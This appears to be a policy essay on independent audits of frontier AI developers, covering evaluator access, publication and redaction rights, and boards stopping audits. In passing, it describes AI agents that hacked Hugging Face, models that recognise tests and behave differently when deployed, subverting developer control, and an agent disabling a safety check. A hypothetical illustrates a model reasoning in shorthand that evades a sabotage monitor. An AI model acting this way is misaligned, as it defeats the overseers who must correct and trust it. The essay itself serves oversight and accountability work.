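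With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. If Larkfield's model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking an answer it could give. Reading the chain of thought or testing a version of the model without refusals would help the evaluator tell which.

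"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. These probabilities help evaluators study rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. She can use the probabilities to calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. But she still has to think of that answer, and a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

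White-box access is full access to a model, including its internal activity and the ability to train it further. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need it because models increasingly recognise tests. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and act differently after release, and its chain of thought might not mention the test. Evaluators with white-box access can look for signs of recognition inside the model and alter its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

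More time and information also prevent false alarms. An evaluator with three weeks can rerun a surprising result and may discover that the test was faulty. If she knows how the company will deploy the model, she can check whether a dangerous answer in testing would get past the finished product's safeguards. Developers therefore benefit from granting better access, because a hurried evaluator can make a model look worse than it is. Even so, Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

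Their paper also tries to define the vague requirement in the EU's Code of Practice that outside evaluators get "appropriate" access. It proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which are separate from the assurance levels despite the similar names. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

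This is sensible, but a company has to choose the level before the evaluation, when it may not know how large the jump is. If Larkfield calls its new model a minor update and grants AL1, the evaluator may lack the tools to prove otherwise.

### The security cost

Deeper access also gives evaluators more they could leak or misuse. Someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat them. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works with several developers may also unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

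METR (2026), an evaluator, reports that in early May hackers probed its public systems using AI agents, tried to break into accounts and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database open to queries through one of its public web pages. In a separate incident, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident, but a developer could reasonably worry about future attacks.

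Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. An evaluator could run white-box tests through an interface without receiving the model itself. Accounts could expire automatically, and logs could record which files the evaluator opened. The evaluator could read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Evaluators can also restrict information among their own staff, as METR (2026) does with six levels of confidentiality. Secure computing environments could eventually allow deeper tests without exposing a company's secrets, but they are still cumbersome. One kind requires everyone involved to be online at the same time.

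These precautions take up the time of employees whom the company may need elsewhere, though standard terms and a single contact person would save some of it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for assessments. That is weak evidence, because companies mostly volunteer only the access they are comfortable giving. A better argument for wider access is that practical precautions can reduce the risks. For instance, having evaluators work on company laptops in the company's offices keeps much of the sensitive material off the evaluators' own servers.

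Developers also fear leaks to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two ideas under discussion in October: having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and banning those evaluators from working at a second developer at the same time. The ban seems tolerable if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work with both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and there are few replacements. Observers could do more damage, because an engineer who wants to describe a safety problem may keep quiet with a manager in the room. Reuters reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

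### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The two companies have since carried out their promises differently.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's employee-level access, announced on 15 October, is meant to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks evaluators need access to a model and also need to know how the company trained it and how its safeguards work.

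OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside assessors. The newsletter thezvi, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms at length. Much of the work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a company trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. (In the table, a dash means unknown.)

| Agreement | Duration | Team | Models | Code and data | Staff contact | Who can refuse a request |
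|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, incident investigation (September) | Eight weeks, or longer if both agree | — | Those involved in Anthropic's incidents | Transcripts | — | Either side can refuse an extension |
| Anthropic and METR, employee-level access (October) | — | Six | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them, without details of model architecture | Internal tools, without customer data or legally privileged files | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Anthropic, for the excluded categories |
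| OpenAI and METR (November) | — | — | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of training, tests and monitoring from that run | — | Either side, because they must agree on access |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research (November) | Four months | Six | Selected released and unreleased models, and checkpoints | Relevant code, training data, test results and monitoring records | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI, for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
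| OpenAI and Transluce (November) | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | — | Selected released and unreleased models | Alignment tests, results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI, through its advance approval |
| OpenAI and Goodfire (November) | — | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Training runs, which Goodfire monitors on its own platform | — | — |

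METR's access at Anthropic is the closest to an employee's. Its six researchers have laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, the risks of models acting against their developers' intentions.

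Anthropic's exclusions of customers' data and privileged conversations with lawyers would probably weaken a safety audit only slightly. METR can assess most risks without the data, and legal privilege is a familiar exception, though a company could hide an awkward discussion by copying in a lawyer. Anthropic's third exclusion, model architecture, matters more. An evaluator would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, because that would make monitoring harder.

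METR has already used close access to examine questions that model tests could not settle. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied heavily on internal evidence that METR could see but not publish.

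Six people still cannot read everything that a frontier developer produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs said the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR could use AI agents to read more, as its researchers did in the Hugging Face investigation, but the researchers found the agents' judgment significantly worse than people's. As access widens, the number of evaluators could become the main limit on what they find.

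### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

Critics of OpenAI's November agreements object mostly to the restrictions on talking to staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

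The omission of Slack could matter a great deal to Apollo's work because a Slack message could be the only record of an incident. For example, an engineer who sees an AI agent switch off a safety check might complain to a colleague without filing a report, and the monitoring system might also miss the event.

Another complaint is that METR's work at OpenAI is too narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this covers less than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will happen only if the two sides agree on its scope. Mowshowitz adds in thezvi that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the programme omits the main thing an Illinois auditor must examine.

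Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine.

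OpenAI replies that it is balancing deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. It calls the agreements a first phase and expects to deepen them. It also told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for an official statement about something they learned informally. Depending on the evaluation, the company gives assessors access to source code, training data and internal monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

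Some of this is persuasive. No employee sees everything either, and METR's own standard for access is what an employee "studying similar questions" would typically have, including training code. The forum's letter asked companies to embed several evaluators, and OpenAI has done better on that point than Anthropic. OpenAI admitted four organisations at once, while Anthropic has given its highest level of access only to METR, after working with it on several earlier reviews. The choice of training run is also not obviously self-serving, since outsiders can understand the criterion "the largest" and METR can set its own priorities within that run.

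But security does not explain all the restrictions. Anthropic also has trade secrets, yet it encourages its staff to speak to METR. OpenAI could let employees approach assessors privately and still forbid them to discuss an unreleased design. The time limits are also hard to reconcile with giving assessors a position like an employee's. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, and a new employee might still be learning where to find information during that time.

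These terms do not yet fulfill Altman's promise, although the work is worth doing. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, considers the agreements reasonable if they lead to broader assessments. Transluce's planned second engagement will be an early test of whether they do. OpenAI says it intends to provide more models, deeper access to its alignment tests, and information about how the results affect release decisions.

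### Building an audit around claims

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI starts from specific safety claims that evidence could support or refute. Apollo will ask whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers' control, or would try, and whether anyone would notice. It will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
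3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

OpenAI had already described outside assessments in similar terms. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented them as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) repeated the idea. The Apollo agreement goes further by committing to specific statements that could turn out to be false.

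Each claim requires different evidence. For claim 1, Apollo can search the training tasks for cases where a model earned a reward by evading a safeguard. Two evaluators could reach different answers on claim 2, because the result depends on how strong the tests are. A single clear example would refute claim 3, but confirming it would require nearly complete records of how OpenAI's staff use its models. For claim 4, Apollo could deliberately make a model misbehave and see whether the monitors catch it, though a model that misbehaved without being made to might hide its reasoning better.

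This makes some kinds of narrowing easier to spot. If Apollo agreed only to "test for deception", OpenAI could withhold the records of internal use and readers might never notice. With claim 3 in writing, it would be obvious that those records were missing. Apollo plans to state which questions it could not assess. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News, but it may withhold material to protect intellectual property, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason applied.

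A company can still narrow the claims that auditors examine. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, so the claim "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" could end up covering only two models over three months. That narrower claim might be true and useful, but a reader could easily forget its limits. The company can also leave a claim out. If Larkfield never claims that thieves could not copy its models, auditors doing a claims-based audit have no reason to check its security against theft.

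Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it was trained to do well on such tests. Auditors who examine only what they can verify may therefore leave out the risks that people worry about most.

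Apollo's claims partly avoid this difficulty because two of them concern the past. Auditors can check records for evidence that a model has already attempted subversion, and better access makes this easier. Cotra is concerned with the harder question of whether a more capable successor will attempt it next year, which a clean record so far does not settle.

Claims would protect an audit better if the company did not write all of them. A regulator could require a basic list of claims from every frontier developer, covering internal use, theft of models and compliance with the company's own framework. If the company could not make a claim on the list, it would have to explain why in writing. The auditor could add claims when she found something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. Under these rules, Larkfield might have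 to state that no model in use, inside or outside the company, had crossed its bioweapon threshold without safeguards. Its lawyers could no longer exclude the stronger internal model by writing "released models" into the contract.

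## Who controls what auditors publish

Suppose Larkfield's auditor gets to audit the stronger internal model and finds that it crossed the bioweapon threshold two months before the safeguards were ready. Larkfield's directors will read her full report, but whether anyone else learns of the finding depends on what her contract lets the company do to the public version.

### Four powers over a report

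A contract that lets a company "review" a report could give it any of four powers.

The mildest way a developer can influence an auditor's report is by correcting facts, which isn't an override when the auditor accepts the correction. An opinion column in the Financial Express also proposes that companies be allowed to challenge errors and supply more evidence, but not to suppress a finding by disputing its wording.

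Redacting secrets is harder to classify. Larkfield overrides the auditor if it removes the failed test over her objection, but not if it removes dangerous details with her agreement. An override does less damage if she can tell readers that something important is missing.

The power to approve the text lets Larkfield hold back the whole document until it likes how everything is worded, including the auditor's judgments. Larkfield overrides the auditor whenever it makes her change a conclusion she would have kept. She may also soften a sentence in advance because she knows Larkfield has to approve it.

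Finally, Larkfield may be able to block publication. Blocking it against the auditor's wishes is plainly an override, and outsiders may never find out, because they may not know a report existed.

Contracts can blur the difference between the power to redact a report and the power to block it. Reuters saw one that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, a developer could use what looks like a redaction clause to block almost an entire report.

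OpenAI accepted quite different terms for two METR publications released within a few weeks of each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, OpenAI and three other developers each received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. They had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In June, however, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides informally understood that these teams would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

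The June terms resembled OpenAI's earlier practice. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said outsiders could publish freely about models they tested after release, but needed its approval to publish results from testing before release. It also had the final say over its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. An informal understanding may soften such terms in ordinary cases, but it offers little protection when a finding is bad enough for the company to insist on its legal rights.

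### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two sources familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, the companies still wanted strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

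The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. Another source, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

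These replies dispute less of Reuters' story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI had held such rights over METR's post less than four months earlier. But Reuters' sources are anonymous, and people close to a negotiation can have reasons to talk to the press during it.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are better evidence of its eventual position. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly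 defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

METR's terms come close to what Amodei promised, but the first tier's do not. A new evaluator may not know which details are sensitive, so Anthropic has a good reason to check its drafts for secrets. That would justify a power to redact them, but Anthropic has kept the power to approve what first-tier evaluators publish. These evaluators are the least able to risk a dispute, since they hope to be promoted to a higher tier.

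### What OpenAI's assessors can publish

Of OpenAI's four outside assessors, Apollo Research negotiated the most detailed publication terms. It will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. According to the terms quoted in thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

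The ban on redacting unfavourable findings has the same weakness as OpenAI's promise not to withhold unfavourable data from Apollo, since OpenAI can nearly always cite confidentiality as its reason. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is more useful, because Apollo can use it without having to prove OpenAI's motives.

Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, an official statement that the information is correct. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records and report any it finds. If the records don't settle the question, it can ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't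 publish the engineer's account.

There is a good case for requiring corroboration, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But OpenAI controls both the records and the attestation, so it has most control over the facts that only an employee knows. OpenAI can also infer from a request for attestation that somebody has been talking, and it might guess who, because Apollo can speak freely only to approved staff. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report, think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi. Apollo's right to report refusals partly addresses this problem, because a report that listed several would embarrass OpenAI.

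Transluce, which is assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, cannot share results about internal-only models with the public. This is a simpler and more serious restriction. If the tests worked well on the released models and badly on a stronger internal one, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the people who might be at risk. Readers of its public report could then think too highly of the tests, even if everything in the report was true.

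ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, and that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face shows how a company can influence a report even when it has no right to approve the text. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July 2026, but spent six days there over three visits.

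According to Wijk and colleagues, they raised questions in their first private report to OpenAI about how the company had compiled the data it gave them. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and how it reasoned.

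Until their third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a large joint project. They then learned that it was usually the name of a single agent, which had given hundreds of assignments to others. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they might have published a misleading account of how the agents organised themselves.

OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the missing data while its own investigation was still under way. But the researchers returned at OpenAI's invitation. A company that wanted a weaker report could have chosen not to invite them back after two days and let them publish what they had, with a paragraph on the limits of the data.

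OpenAI then redacted the public version. The researchers' private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

This is a fairly good way to redact, because readers can see where the company intervened. But someone who wants to judge whether an agent knew it was doing wrong needs the agent's exact words, and a paraphrase contains the researcher's interpretation.

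The researchers also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and this influence is harder to trace. They describe no contract term that required them to make these changes.

A footnote in the report helps explain why they might have done so anyway. METR wants developers to keep sharing information about incidents, and the researchers wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected their "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

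This unusually candid admission makes the report more trustworthy because it discloses the pressure, but also less trustworthy because readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Stronger publication rights would not remove this pressure, because it did not require OpenAI to threaten anyone or invoke a contract. A law requiring companies to admit investigators after serious incidents would help more, because investigators would have no reason to worry that a company would shut them out after a severe report.

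METR and Redwood accepted much tighter limits when they attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents in another project that summer. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what had been redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

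Secrecy was easier to justify here because a detailed account of vulnerabilities in a monitoring system could help an attacker or an AI agent exploit them. That reason weakens once the company has fixed them. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. A better agreement would set a date for publishing the details after someone had checked the fixes.

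### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it removes some evidence from the public versions. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to nonpublic material. For the first report, METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

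In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, so readers could see how the report had changed under review (METR, 2026). In May it did the same for a report on the risk that Claude could automate research and development, and advised readers to use the original review.

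In that original review, METR thought that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. If METR had published only an updated review, readers might have missed how weak the company's first argument was. Publishing both versions takes almost no extra work, and other auditors could easily do the same.

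Anthropic formally had more power over a review in October. It could veto publication and redact any part, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under terms that predated METR's employee-level access, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's feedback, but did not change any conclusions during its publication check.

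The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also found that examples withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

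That last finding is a good reason to let auditors see what a company redacts. Anyone who read only the public report would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake. METR could tell readers that the redacted evidence made the monitoring look worse, without printing the examples themselves.

Anthropic also deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear. However, the public sees only the reviews that a company does not veto. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed any, but its publication of one critical review does not show how it would treat a more damaging one. Evaluators should at least have the right to disclose that a company has vetoed a review.

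The most heavily redacted work was METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR's statement on the redactions, carried in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet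 immer schneller voran*, refers to a table of the key evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

In September, Cotra argued that evidence about risk should be public, because safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. The November report is a strong example of her concern. Experts who doubt METR's estimate cannot reanalyse the data, and a second evaluator cannot learn from METR's mistakes, if it made any. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is partly safety, since publishing how it speeds up AI research could help rivals do the same, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead. If Anthropic let a second independent team read the same evidence, the public would no longer have to rely on METR's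 judgment alone, and no secrets would reach competitors.

The table compares the powers that companies held with how they used them. (A dash means unknown.)

| Work | Company's power over publication | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers (May) | Decide which non-public evidence to release | Removed nothing else important, beyond what the report marks |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Approve the text | METR changed no conclusions or tone |
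| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face (August) | Redact non-public information | Allowed 30 raw quotations; feedback also affected emphasis and tone |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic (October) | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring (October) | Redact a broad summary | — |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic (November) | Redact non-public information | Removed much of the key evidence |
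| SecureBio at Anthropic | Approve the text | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Keep results on internal-only models from the public | — |

Companies interfered least in June and in the October misalignment review, even though they had the most power then. The most likely explanation is that those evaluators had seen less. The October review relied on one document, while the November team had spent weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and so had much more confidential information to leave out. As evaluators gain deeper access, disputes will probably shift from whether they can publish a conclusion to how much of the supporting evidence they can include.

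### A finding that rests on a trade secret

Larkfield has developed a training method that makes its models reason in shorthand, which cuts its computing costs by a third. No competitor knows about it. Larkfield also has a monitoring system that reads its models' reasoning and raises an alarm if they seem to be planning sabotage.

The auditor tests the monitor by planting 20 acts of sabotage. The monitor catches 18 when the model reasons in ordinary English, but only 7 when the model uses the shorthand. The auditor concludes that Larkfield's monitoring would miss most sabotage by its newest model, but she has to mention the secret to explain why.

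If Larkfield has full approval over the text, its lawyers can reject the whole passage and offer a replacement: "The monitor's performance varied between test conditions." The auditor can accept this sentence, which is true but nearly useless, or publish nothing. Readers of the sentence have no reason to suspect that it replaced a serious finding.

Under redaction with disclosure, Larkfield can remove the description of the shorthand but not the auditor's conclusion. The auditor writes that the monitor missed 13 of 20 planted acts in one condition, and that Larkfield has removed an explanation readers would need to judge how often this condition occurs. Illinois will require the company to describe and justify its redactions where it safely can, but here the auditor describes their effect herself. Larkfield may object that even the number 13 is confidential, because a competitor could use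 it to guess what changed. She could then say only that the monitoring is weaker than Larkfield's public account suggests and that the company has withheld the evidence, so the public would still be warned but could not check her conclusion.

An independent redaction reviewer could settle the dispute over the number. The Financial Express column proposes that a reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm, and the same approach could work for trade secrets. The reviewer reads the full report and asks Larkfield what a competitor could learn from each disputed sentence. A competitor could not reconstruct the shorthand from a failure rate, so the reviewer keeps the number. The reviewer also lets the auditor say that the problem began with a recent change in how the model reasons, but removes the details of the method. If the auditor or Larkfield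 still disagrees, the disagreement appears in the published report.

This gives readers the most information, but it adds another person who knows the secret. Few people understand both frontier models and trade secrets well enough to do the job. Larkfield could also try to choose a sympathetic reviewer or prolong the review until the new model is on sale. The contract should name the reviewer before the audit begins and set a deadline, perhaps ten working days. If the reviewer misses it, the auditor should be free to publish her conclusion at once, without the disputed details.

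## Whether a board can suspend or dismiss its auditor

Publication rights help Larkfield's auditor only if she stays in the job long enough to write a report. The board can prevent a report in four ways. It can suspend her by ordering an audit pause, dismiss her before she has finished, or decline to renew her contract, so that she leaves on the agreed date with or without a replacement. It can also withdraw her access by closing her accounts or not answering her requests, while she formally remains the auditor.

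Dismissing an auditor usually requires a recorded decision. Non-renewal is easier to disguise, because every contract ends eventually and a company rarely has to explain why it didn't renew one. Managers can also withdraw an auditor's access without asking the board, and doing so may not breach the contract. According to UA.News, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold some material.

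### The argument for override protection

The case for limiting these powers rests on three premises:

1. A board gains from stopping an audit that is heading for a bad finding.
2. A stopped audit leaves no finding.
3. Outsiders cannot tell why an audit stopped.

If all three hold, a board that can freely suspend or dismiss its auditor will stop some of the audits that matter most, and the public won't learn what those audits would have found. Even honest directors have a reason to stop an auditor they believe is wrong, because they expect her report to do the company undeserved harm.

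A lawyer might object to premise 1 that directors have legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, and Delaware courts expect directors to monitor the business's most important risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. If a developer's directors stopped a safety audit because they feared the result, that decision would be some of the best evidence a future plaintiff could use against them.

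But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and a plaintiff has to show bad faith, usually after a disaster. Shareholders who want the next model on sale may be glad that the audit stopped. Anthropic's directors have a slightly wider duty because the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its mission against profit (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). However, Delaware lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over that balance. Directors' duties make it riskier to stop an audit recklessly, but a board can still stop one for almost any reason that looks sensible in the minutes.

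Premise 2 is too strong. A dismissed auditor still knows what she found, and she may already have told the company. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, gave OpenAI two private reports before they finished. Her successor may also find the same failed test. But confidentiality clauses usually outlast the engagement, and the successor has to start again, so the model may have been on sale for months before the successor reaches that test. In Illinois, where developers are allowed to restrict copying, a dismissed auditor could also have to leave without her notes.

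Outsiders can sometimes tell why an audit stopped, which counts against premise 3. For example, Anthropic halted its own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and published the reason a few days later. But a company dealing with a real breach may not be able to describe it yet, and for the first few weeks outsiders can't tell whether it is silent for that reason or because it is hiding something.

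Real emergencies are also the best argument against protecting audits too rigidly. If someone steals the auditor's laptop, Larkfield has to cut off its access within minutes, without waiting for a tribunal. Larkfield must also be able to replace an incompetent auditor, since an auditor nobody can remove has little reason to work hard. These are good reasons to let managers close an account immediately and to let somebody dismiss an auditor for cause, but they don't show that the same managers should decide whether the audit ends.

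### What a disclosed stop would reveal

Lawmakers could leave boards free to stop audits but require them to say publicly when they do. To see what readers could learn from such a notice, imagine 100 audits, of which 20 are heading for a bad finding. Boards stop 90% of those 20. They also stop 5% of the other 80, because of a security breach, for example, or a poor auditor. (The numbers are invented.)

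| | Heading for a bad finding | Not heading for one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Finished | 2 | 76 | 78 |

Stopping the audit concealed a bad finding in 18 of the 22 stopped audits (about 82%). If boards can keep the stops secret, the public sees only the 78 finished audits, 97% of them clean, and concludes that the industry is in good shape. Requiring boards to disclose the stops lets readers infer that each one probably concealed a bad finding.

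A board might still stop an audit because readers would then be 82% sure of a bad finding instead of certain. But bad findings differ in severity. If Larkfield's is mild, the company would rather publish it than let readers assume it is of average severity. Once companies with mild findings publish them, the findings in the audits that are still stopped are worse on average. Readers then assume worse of any company that stops an audit, which gives the company with the next mildest finding a reason to publish too. Economists call this unravelling, and it could lead many boards to let audits finish even though no law forbids them to stop one.

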